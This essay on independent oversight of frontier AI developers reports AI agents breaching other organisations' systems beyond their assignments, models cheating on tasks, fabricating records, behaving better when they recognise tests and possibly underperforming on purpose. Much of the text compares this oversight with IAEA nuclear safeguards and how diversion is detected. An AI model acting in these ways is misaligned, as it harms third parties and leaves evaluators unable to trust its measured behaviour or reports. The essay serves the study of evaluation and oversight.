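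Such findings are more informative than a second opinion on the overall risk, because the developer can reproduce the flaw and fix it. They don't show how many flaws remain, since two teams that each found new vulnerabilities in three weeks would probably have found more with more time.

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model with its cyber safeguards switched off. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, The Next Web reported in September 2026. OpenAI had already placed Astra at the highest cyber risk level in its framework, based on what the model could do. The institute also measured how often Astra exceeded its instructions.

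Even an independent measurement can depend on a scoring decision. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its estimates varied with how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that each take a person eight hours. It completes 45 honestly, cheats on 15 and fails 40. Its success rate is 60 per cent if cheating counts as success, 45 per cent if it counts as failure, and 53 per cent if the tester discards the attempts where it cheated. Its time horizon is therefore shorter than eight hours if cheating counts as failure, and longer under the other two rules. Counting cheating as failure makes sense when measuring useful work, but a model that can cheat on a test may have the skills a safety assessor is looking for.

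### Incidents that developers did not see

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It disclosed this the next day.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records of past cybersecurity tests. It found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and announced them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. According to Anadolu Agency, these tests dated back to April. Anthropic reported another incident on 9 September. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026)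 described further cases from its tests and internal use, including some that involved US government websites. Anthropic considered these much less serious.

OpenAI traced the July attack to its agents only after the victim disclosed it. Anthropic found its incidents itself, but only after another company's trouble gave it a reason to look. The evidence had been in Anthropic's records for up to three months, just as signs of corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant had been visible for years. An absence of known incidents in June 2026 was therefore weak evidence that the agents were under control.

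These cases can't show what share of incidents developers detect, because undetected incidents aren't counted. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that figure yet. As with near misses, the count may also be growing partly because of more searching.

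The searches changed Anthropic's view of its risk. On 24 July, six days before Anthropic announced the three incidents, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 cited an assessment that Fable 5 posed "very low" alignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. By 1 September, Anthropic instead rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", citing the incidents as the reason. The incidents had already happened when Anthropic published the earlier rating, so the change shows that the rating depended on what the company had not yet found.

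### Models that recognise a test

A safety test is useful only if the model would behave much the same way outside it. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI found each generation of its models to be better at recognising tests. A more capable model is more likely to detect signs of a test, such as invented data or an obstacle that seems designed to tempt it.

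Suppose a model misbehaves 10 per cent of the time when it believes a task is real and 1 per cent when it suspects a test. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2.8 per cent. If its successor recognises 95 per cent but otherwise behaves identically, the measured rate will fall to about 1.5 per cent. The developer would report that misbehaviour had almost halved, when the new model was only better at spotting tests.

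In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, found signs that models behave better when they think they are being tested. They trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, not to take covert actions, such as lying or deliberately doing badly on a test. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these thoughts and rarer when they added them, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. The training may have made the models more honest, but some of the improvement probably came from their recognising the tests.

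Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. In November 2026 Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published a comparison of how well six OpenAI models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Depending on the model, they mentioned being evaluated in 57 to 84 per cent of test attempts but in only 5 to 24 per cent of real cases.

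The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of the gap. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it respected the warning 61 per cent of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it respected the warning only 23 per cent of the time, perhaps because it took the warning for a trick. The test cases matched the real ones only roughly. Still, the result means testers cannot correct for the problem by assuming that every model behaves better under observation.

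If a developer and an independent evaluator such as METR both run artificial tests and the model recognises both, their results may agree and both be wrong. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's warning that models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe. A model could also deliberately underperform on a dangerous task to improve its chances of release.

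Observing models in real use avoids some of these problems, but outsiders need the developer's permission to see the records. OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for failures, and these agents have caught models fabricating records without telling the user. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* notes that such searches can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary use.

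### The case for self-assessment

Developers have good reasons to do much of this work themselves. Their staff know how they trained a model, which tests failed and what went wrong in earlier versions. Outsiders may need weeks to learn as much. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and a researcher from another organisation had six days at OpenAI's offices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three had so much material to examine that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

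An outside review of every model could delay releases or come out after people had started using the model. Anthropic released new models on 1 and 22 September 2026, but METR did not publish its reviews of two sections of the company's August risk report until 20 October and 5 November.

Confidentiality also limits what developers report. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that some safety information would help malicious actors and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. An evaluator that holds this information also becomes a target for attackers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

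These are strong reasons to involve developers in testing, but weaker reasons to let them alone judge whether their models are safe. Banks and drug companies are inspected even though they know more about their products than their inspectors do. An outside evaluator can examine secrets without publishing them, and a developer can allow time for a review by starting it before the model is finished.

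### From company reports to audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes auditors with secure access to private information. They would check developers' safety claims and examine the whole company, including its security, internal use of AI and decision-making. Audit findings would expire when a model or its safeguards changed enough to invalidate them.

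The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and mainly assess particular systems. At level 2, they would see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and consider risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and say the most advanced should reach level 2 soon. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

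Brundage and colleagues also want to stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and to find new ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. The pollution audits in Gujarat support both ideas. But those audits could be checked by taking a second reading at the same chimney, and AI audits often have no equivalent check. Some of the proposal's many authors also work for organisations that could win auditing work.

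In September 2026 Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic gave this access to six METR staff in October. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models. thezvi sets out Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

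| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, apart from customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
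| Using what staff say | METR may publish its own assessments, subject to the redactions | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence |

If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers will at least know about the gap. But an employee's warning may be hardest to confirm when it concerns something the company has not written down. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

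Fear of dismissal could also discourage staff from making the reports that an evaluator most needs. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, but staff could fear dismissal whichever account is right.

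Anthropic has a different independence problem. It also named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay for its work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

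Nearly all of this access depends on the developers' consent. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading companies signed a voluntary White House accord that encourages them to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. In a 30 November essay, Amodei called for a law requiring independent testing and embedded evaluators. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the proposal would let regulators block a company from releasing a model, or even from training it or using it internally, if they found the risk unacceptable.

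## How nuclear inspectors measure the chance of catching a diversion

Nuclear inspectors have firmer rights than outside evaluators of AI models, who can examine the models only as far as the developers allow. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, member states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA and let its inspectors check it. The inspectors can work out how likely they would be to notice if a given amount of declared material disappeared, though they cannot observe whether a government wants a bomb.

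The standard inspection agreement under the treaty aims at "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020, *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*). It also aims to deter diversion through the risk of early detection, but it does not define "timely" or "significant". According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005), an advisory group of safeguards experts spent several years turning this aim into four quantities: the amount of material, the time to detection, the detection probability and the false alarm probability. In 1977 the group proposed values for all four as provisional guidelines for planning and judging inspections. The IAEA now commonly plans its sampling for a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 per cent, and generally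 keeps the false alarm probability low, for example at 1 per cent.

### How much and how soon

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The timeliness goal is the IAEA's target for how soon inspectors should detect the diversion of that amount. It is based on the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a state must separate it from the used fuel before making a bomb with it. Uranium is usable in a bomb only if enough of it is the isotope uranium-235, so most reactor fuel would need further enrichment.

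| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months | 3 months |
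| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The amounts and conversion times come from the IAEA's glossary, and the timeliness goals come from Carlson and colleagues. The one-month goal for highly enriched uranium is still in use. The IAEA cited it in a July 2025 letter to Iran, according to the agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

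For its conversion times, the IAEA assumes that the state has already built its secret workshops, practised with substitute materials and tested the rest of the bomb. This is a cautious assumption, because few states would be so well prepared.

The significant quantities may be too high. Cochran and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the IAEA should cut its figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth. They estimated that a technically advanced state could make a one-kiloton bomb from 1 kg of plutonium and a 20-kiloton bomb from 3 kg.

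### Following the material through a plant

The operator of a nuclear plant divides the plant into areas, records every transfer of nuclear material into and out of each one, and reports the totals to the IAEA through its government. About once a year, the operator counts or measures all the material on hand.

Inspectors compare these records with reports from the plants that sent or received the material, then check a sample of the material itself. They can read serial numbers, weigh containers, measure radiation, or send samples to the IAEA's laboratories in Austria. Used fuel stored under water gives off a blue glow, which lets inspectors tell it from dummy fuel without lifting it out.

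Once inspectors have measured a container's contents, they can close it with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it, and install a camera to record what happens nearby. If the seal is intact at the next visit and the recording shows nothing unusual, they can rely on the old measurement. Inspectors have "continuity of knowledge" when an unbroken record shows where the verified material is and that nobody has tampered with it. If the seal is broken, they have to measure the contents again, although staff may have broken it by accident and nothing may be missing.

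A state that wanted to hide a theft could replace the missing items with dummies, falsify its records, or borrow material from another plant during an inspection. To catch borrowing, the IAEA can inspect both plants at the same time.

### How many containers to check

Suppose a store holds 100 cans, each containing 2 kg of plutonium. To obtain 8 kg, a state could empty four cans and hope that inspectors don't choose any of them. If inspectors check n of N cans at random, each emptied can has a chance of about 1 − n/N of escaping. The chance that all d emptied cans escape is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β, the highest chance of missing the diversion that the inspectors will accept, gives the formula in the IAEA's glossary:

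n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d)).

For a 90 per cent chance of detection, β is 0.1, so inspectors need to check 100 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)), or about 44 cans. A 50 per cent chance takes 16 checks and a 20 per cent chance takes six. A state that wanted enough material for ten bombs would have to empty 40 cans, and six checks would then give a 90 per cent chance of catching it.

The number of cans inspectors must check depends heavily on what counts as a significant quantity. If 1 kg were enough for a bomb, the state would need to open only one can, and inspectors would have to check 90 of the 100. Larger stores also require more checks for the same assurance. With 1,000 cans, the state would still need to empty only four, but inspectors would have to check 438.

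The formula assumes that inspectors always recognise an emptied can when they check it. If they recognised only 80 per cent of emptied cans, 44 checks would give an 82 per cent chance of detection. A state could also take 80 grams from every can, leaving each one short by only 4 per cent, which a quick radiation check might miss. Inspectors therefore use quick checks on many cans to find empty ones and precise measurements on a few to find small shortfalls.

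More measurements also mean more false alarms. If each of 44 checks has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly showing that material is missing, the chance of at least one false alarm is 36 per cent even if nothing is missing. When a can appears to contain too little material, inspectors can draw a further sample, and the IAEA investigates and consults the state before deciding whether the state has broken its agreement.

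### Material unaccounted for

Inspectors can count fuel rods and sealed cans, so the records should match the stock exactly. An exact match is impossible at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel and extracts the plutonium. The plutonium moves through the plant as a liquid or powder, some of it sticks to pipes and filters, and every measurement has some error.

Inspectors start with what the plant held at the beginning of the year, add what came in, and subtract what went out and what remains at the end. The result is called material unaccounted for. If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends with 560 kg, then 40 kg is unaccounted for. That is five significant quantities, but it may just be measurement error.

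For reprocessing plants, the IAEA expects a measurement error of about 1 per cent when closing the balance, a standard it set in the 1970s from operating experience. At 8,000 kg a year, this gives a standard deviation of 80 kg. Suppose inspectors set the alarm threshold so that measurement error alone would trigger it in one year out of 20. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kg. For the alarm to have a 95 per cent chance of going off, a state would have to take another 1.645 standard deviations, bringing the total to about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

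If the state took only 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would be about 6 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if it took nothing. The annual balance therefore gives almost no information about whether enough plutonium for one bomb is missing. Even if the state took 8 kg every month, or 96 kg in the year, it would have about a two-thirds chance of avoiding an alarm. To detect a loss of 8 kg with 95 per cent probability and a 5 per cent false alarm rate, operators would need to reduce the error from 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent.

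Cochran reached a similar conclusion by comparing 8 kg with the differences that reprocessing plants normally report. He wrote that a state could divert a significant quantity undetected in about a month from a large plant, or in a year from a pilot plant a tenth of the size. His estimate for the pilot plant is too pessimistic. If its error were also 1 per cent, a loss of 8 kg would equal one standard deviation, and the annual balance would have about a 26 per cent chance of revealing it. But Carlson and colleagues, who have worked on safeguards inside and outside the IAEA, agree that accounting cannot detect the loss of one significant quantity a year at the largest plants.

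### What other measures add

One remedy is to close the balance more often. Suppose the large plant does so every month, with an error of 1 per cent of that month's plutonium, or about 6.7 kg, and inspectors adjust the alarm so that a plant with nothing missing still has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each year. If a state took 24 kg in one month, the chance of detection would rise from 9 per cent to about 83 per cent. If it took 2 kg a month for a year instead, the chance would be only about 11 per cent. Frequent balances therefore mainly help inspectors detect quick thefts. They are also less accurate than this example suggests, because operators have to estimate how much plutonium is in the pipes and tanks while the plant is running, and the error in that estimate doesn't shrink with the period.

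Inspectors also use cameras, seals and radiation detectors at doorways, which may detect the removal of eight kilograms of plutonium however much other plutonium passes through the plant each year. The chance of detection at a large plant is therefore higher than the 6 per cent that accounting alone provides. It is also harder to calculate, because it depends on whether the inspectors have thought of every route out of the building. Reactor analysts face the same difficulty when they list the ways an accident could begin.

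Inspectors can also look for signs of forbidden work that would never appear in the accounts. At uranium enrichment plants, they wipe surfaces with cloth and analyse the particles they pick up. Particles of highly enriched uranium are evidence of cheating at a plant declared to make only low enriched uranium. The nuclear expert Marvin Miller, whom Cochran quotes, thought this sampling had greatly improved the chance of detecting production of highly enriched uranium since 1995. However, he warned that inspectors still could not detect a plant making more low enriched uranium than declared.

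### The detection probability that deters

A simple inspection game shows how much detection is enough. Suppose a government gains G if it diverts material in secret, suffers a penalty P if inspectors catch it in time to stop it, and gets neither if it complies. If the detection probability is q, its expected return from diverting material is (1 − q)G − qP. This is negative, so that complying is the better choice, when

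q > G / (G + P).

If the penalty is as large as the gain, the detection probability has to be above 50 per cent to deter a diversion. In the store of 100 cans, this takes about 16 checks. If the penalty is nine times the gain, the probability has to be above 10 per cent, which takes three checks. If the penalty is a ninth of the gain, it has to be above 90 per cent, which takes about 44 checks.

A penalty deters only if the government expects to suffer it. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but its inspectors cannot impose sanctions. If detection, which has probability q, leads to the penalty P with probability r, and the government otherwise keeps its gain G, then deterrence requires q × r to exceed G/(G + P). When the penalty equals the gain, this threshold is 50 per cent, so a 40 per cent chance that the Security Council will act is too low to deter even if detection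 is certain. Roberts (2012) argues in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials* that more money and better technology for inspections will not help unless countries decide what to do once the IAEA has found a violation.

The IAEA cannot use the game to choose a target detection probability, because nobody knows how much a particular government would value a bomb or fear a penalty. If its leaders believed their survival depended on having a bomb, perhaps no penalty would deter them. Carlson and colleagues recall that in 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada conceded that no safeguards were guaranteed to stop a country determined on aggression from making bombs.

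Deterrence also makes inspections look unnecessary. If inspections deter diversion, inspectors find nothing year after year, and the states that fund the inspections may cut them. The detection probability then falls, and diversion could become worthwhile again.

### Detection that comes too late

Cochran's main objection is that inspectors could detect a diversion and still be too late to prevent a bomb. He considers the IAEA's conversion time of seven to ten days for metal reasonable. He estimates that in July 1945 Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb within nine days of receiving the metal. But the IAEA's timeliness goal for the same material is a month. Even if inspectors detected the loss within ten days, he argues, there would not be enough time for IAEA staff to report to the agency's board and the board to report to the Security Council, let alone for diplomatic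 pressure to work. He also notes that limited resources and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals required.

The timing of visits matters as much as their number. If inspectors come on a fixed day each month, a state can remove plutonium metal just after they leave and make it into weapon parts before they return. If they make the same twelve visits a year at random, the chance of at least one visit is about 28 per cent in any given ten days and 50 per cent in any three weeks. The standard agreement lets the IAEA make some routine inspections without notice. Some seals and monitoring equipment can also send data to the agency between visits, if the state agrees.

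Late detection can still deter a government that expects to be caught after finishing its first bomb, because it has to consider whether the bomb is worth the sanctions, isolation or attack that might follow. In the inspection game, however, late detection has to be more likely than timely detection to deter the same government. If detection always comes too late, the government keeps its gain whether or not it is caught, so its expected return is G − qP. Deterrence then requires q to exceed G/P rather than G/(G + P). If the penalty is twice the gain, the necessary detection probability rises from 33 per cent to 50 per cent. If the penalty is no larger than the gain, late detection cannot deter.

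Cochran is therefore right that the one-month goal gives little assurance of stopping a well-prepared state that already has plutonium or highly enriched uranium in metal form. His objection is weaker for low enriched uranium, which would take such a state three to twelve months to convert, and for states that still have to build their workshops. In those cases governments could have several months to respond after an alarm.

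### Attaining the goals and preventing a bomb

By the early 1980s the IAEA had developed a way to score its own inspections. For each plant, it assessed whether inspectors had achieved the required detection probability, covered enough of the material and visited often enough. It reported the results to its board every year. The scores measure more than the amount of inspection work, because they are tied to the chance of catching a diversion of a stated size, but they apply only to material and plants the inspectors know about.

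*What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* (Bytchkov and Hibbs, 2022) reports that the IAEA attained 100 per cent of its inspection goals in Iraq before 1991. During that time Iraq was running a secret nuclear weapons programme, much of it at sites it had not declared. The score could be accurate and still not cover those sites. Roberts also found that, in the four most prominent recent cases of illicit nuclear activity, the IAEA appeared to meet its timeliness goals in all four countries but detected the violation only in North Korea.

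A missed goal is not evidence of a diversion either. Roberts also reports that the agency rarely met its timeliness goals overall, because it lacked the resources to inspect every plant often enough, including hundreds that posed very little risk. Between 1987 and 2010 the number of significant quantities under safeguards rose fivefold while inspection days stayed about the same, so inspectors had about a fifth as much time for each quantity. The detection probability may have fallen by less than that, because seals, cameras and automatic monitors can replace some visits.

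The IAEA has since moved away from applying the same goals to every plant of a given type. It now analyses how each state could obtain material for a bomb and designs its inspections accordingly. This approach directs effort towards the most likely routes and accounts for secret plants, but it makes success harder to measure. In 2022 Bytchkov and Hibbs wrote that the agency had no official definition of effectiveness and no method for evaluating its new state-by-state plans.

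In 2021, Bytchkov and two colleagues proposed a way to score an inspection plan. Experts would estimate the probability that each inspection procedure would detect the sign of diversion it was meant to find, and the IAEA would combine these estimates into a score for the whole plan. Inspectors could check some of the estimates by hiding dummy cans in a store and seeing how often their colleagues found them. They have no comparable way to check the estimated chance of finding a plant that a state never declared.

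## Undeclared nuclear activity and the loss of access in Iran

A state can let inspectors account for every gram of its declared plutonium and uranium and still build a bomb from undeclared material. Inspectors therefore have to check whether a declaration is accurate, which the IAEA calls correctness, and whether it includes everything, which the IAEA calls completeness. Weighing cans and closing material balances tests correctness but reveals little about completeness.

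A government that wants a bomb will probably choose the route on which it is least likely to be caught. Suppose inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a diversion from declared stocks and a 5 per cent chance of finding a secret enrichment plant. A patient government will build the secret plant, and raising the 90 per cent to 99 would not make inspectors more likely to catch it. Guarding the declared stocks is still worthwhile, because it pushes the government towards a secret plant, which costs more and takes longer.

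### Iraq, North Korea and South Africa

The IAEA met all its inspection goals in Iraq before 1991, while a weapons programme went on mostly out of its sight. At the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, inspectors regularly checked reactor fuel while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings on the same site. Routine inspections covered agreed points in declared plants. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used that right to look for a hidden plant.

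After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. They found that Iraq had been enriching uranium with large electromagnets. The United States had used this method for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned it as inefficient, so few analysts expected anyone to revive it.

Accounting for declared material had still been useful. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel, which would have been its quickest route to a bomb. It had not finished when the war began. The inspectors' perfect score fairly reflected how well they had monitored that fuel, but many people had taken it to cover all of Iraq's nuclear activity.

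North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The government declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces at its reprocessing plant in Yongbyon and took samples of plutonium and waste.

The IAEA used the samples to date the reprocessing. Plutonium from a reactor includes some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again from zero. After one year there are about five atoms of americium for every 100 of plutonium-241, after two years about ten, and after three about 16. The IAEA found plutonium of several ages, which pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991 rather than a single one. The plutonium also did not match the waste supposedly produced with it.

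The IAEA now knew that the declaration was wrong, but it could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. US satellite photographs showed two sites where North Korea might have hidden waste that would show which it was. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT.

South Africa posed the opposite problem, because it had run a weapons programme and wanted to prove that the programme was over. It joined the NPT in July 1991, and in March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that the country had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining. Inspectors had to establish whether the highly enriched uranium in storage was all that South Africa had ever made.

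A material balance alone could not settle this. If an enrichment plant processes 500 tonnes of natural uranium over its life, containing about 3,550 kg of uranium-235, a 1 per cent error would be more than 35 kg, well over one significant quantity. The inspectors therefore examined years of daily operating records to work out how much the plant could have produced. They also interviewed staff and visited former weapons sites, which South Africa opened to them. In September 1993 the IAEA reported that the possible production was consistent with the declaration.

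The South African finding depended heavily on the government's cooperation. A less willing government could have withheld or forged the operating records. Even with full access, inspectors took about two years and could report only that they had found no sign of missing material.

### Wider access and new kinds of evidence

Because of these cases, the IAEA's members agreed to give inspectors more information and access to more places. In 1997 the agency's board approved the model for the Additional Protocol, an agreement that each state can add to its existing safeguards agreement. A state that adopts it must describe its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, including research that uses no nuclear material and workshops that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can then visit places beyond the declared plants, usually with 24 hours' notice, to check for undeclared work or resolve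 an inconsistency. This "complementary access", as the IAEA calls it, is much wider than the access inspectors had in Iraq before 1991, but it does not let them search the whole country at will.

Inspectors can collect environmental samples on these visits. In 2019 and 2020 they went to three undeclared locations in Iran, at Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, and found man-made uranium particles at each. Rafael Grossi, the director general of the IAEA, told its board that Iran had repeatedly failed to give a technically credible explanation and had tried to sanitise the sites. Such particles are difficult to remove and can remain after the equipment and people that produced them are gone. But inspectors cannot determine from a few particles how much uranium was once there or where it went.

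IAEA analysts also study scientific papers, trade records, news reports and commercial satellite images, none of which require the state's permission. In February 2026 analysts saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). The traffic gave the agency a reason to ask for an inspection, but the images did not establish its purpose. The vehicles could have been there to remove uranium, clear rubble or reinforce the entrance.

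By the end of June 2025, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force and 47 states with safeguards agreements did not. Adoption is voluntary, so a government planning secret work can decline to adopt one.

### Counting states with the broader conclusion

Where a state has both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, the IAEA tries to judge whether any undeclared material exists. If it finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activity, it can conclude that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful use, which it calls the "broader conclusion". The IAEA's findings for 2024 cover 190 states.

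| Safeguards in force | States | Conclusion for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Full agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful use |
| Full agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | 61 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
| Full agreement, no Additional Protocol | 31 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
| Full agreement with an outdated protocol for states with little or no material | 15 | None |
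| Agreements on particular items (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | Those items remained in peaceful use |
| Voluntary agreements with the five nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Material in selected plants remained in peaceful use or left safeguards as the agreements allow |

For 2025, the number of states with the broader conclusion was again 75, and 63 were still under evaluation, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The second group grows when states adopt the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more to evaluate, so its increase from 61 to 63 does not mean that two more states came under suspicion.

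The 75 measures how much assurance inspectors can give, not how safe the world is from nuclear dangers. Morocco received the broader conclusion for the first time for 2024. Its nuclear programme didn't need to change, because the IAEA only had to finish its evaluation. Ukraine did not receive the conclusion for 2025 because the war kept inspectors away from some of its declared material. The European Union notes that the agency found nothing in Ukraine to raise a proliferation concern.

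The count also gives every state the same weight, whether it has a hospital radiation source or a large nuclear industry. Japan, which has the broader conclusion, owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium (over 5,000 significant quantities), most of which is stored in Britain and France. The conclusion is about what Japan does with its plutonium, so it would be the same if the stock doubled. A measure of how quickly governments could build bombs would rank states very differently.

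### Judging a whole state

The IAEA used to apply the same criteria to every plant of a given type, so countries with more plants received more inspections, even if their governments were open and had no known interest in weapons. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes the latest version of the state-by-state planning that replaced those uniform criteria.

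A group of IAEA staff first identifies the paths by which the state could obtain material for a bomb. The state might divert declared material, misuse a declared plant, build a secret one, or combine these. The group then estimates how long each path would take, given the state's industry and expertise. To make the estimates comparable, experts from 13 states and the European Commission helped define a model secret plant, with standard times for processing one significant quantity. A path is near term if the state could complete it within two years, medium term if it would take two to five years, and long term if it would take more than five.

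Each path gets a detection goal, which is higher for shorter paths and for those that use plutonium, highly enriched uranium, enrichment or reprocessing. The group sets a performance target for detecting each step, then chooses inspections and other checks to meet the targets. For secret steps, the checks include complementary access and analysis of information at headquarters.

Planning inspections state by state directs inspectors to the most likely routes to a bomb, but Russia and several other governments objected when the IAEA set out to extend the approach in 2012. They feared that officials would treat states differently for political reasons, and that intelligence from rival governments would influence the results. Under uniform criteria, a government could see which inspections to expect and check that its neighbours were getting the same ones. A judgement that draws on confidential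 information about a whole country is harder to audit.

The IAEA published two explanatory documents in 2013 and 2014, and from 2019 to 2023 it made the method more consistent. It maintains that the plans differ because states have different technical capabilities, agreements and safeguards conclusions, and that it does not discriminate between them. It also reports that the revised procedure gives reproducible results. These responses answer the complaint about uneven treatment better than the complaint about auditing, because the instructions for setting the targets are internal. An outsider would want to know how often two groups given the same file would set the same targets.

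By mid-2025 the IAEA had used the revised procedure, the most systematic version of the method, for 45 states. All of them already had the broader conclusion, so they were the countries about which the agency had the fewest doubts. The agency was still adapting the procedure for other states, where more is uncertain and a mistake could matter more.

The new plans have also made the amount of inspection a poorer guide to progress. In almost every state, the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell. The IAEA may be getting more from each visit, or it may have fitted the plans to its existing resources, which it had to stay within. Performance targets could help distinguish these explanations if the agency measured whether it met them.

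To score a whole inspection plan, as Bytchkov and two colleagues proposed in 2021, the IAEA would have to combine experts' estimates for its separate checks. If the chances of detecting the steps on a path are p₁, p₂ and so on, and the checks are independent, the chance of detecting at least one step is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

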